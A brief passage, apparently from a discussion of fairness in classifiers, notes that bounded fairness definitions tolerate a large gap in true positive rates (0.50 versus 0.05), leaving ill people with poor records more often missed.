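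The bounded definitions allow a much larger gap in return. The true positive rates in the example are 0.50 and 0.05, so the classifier is still much more likely to miss ill people in the group with poor records.
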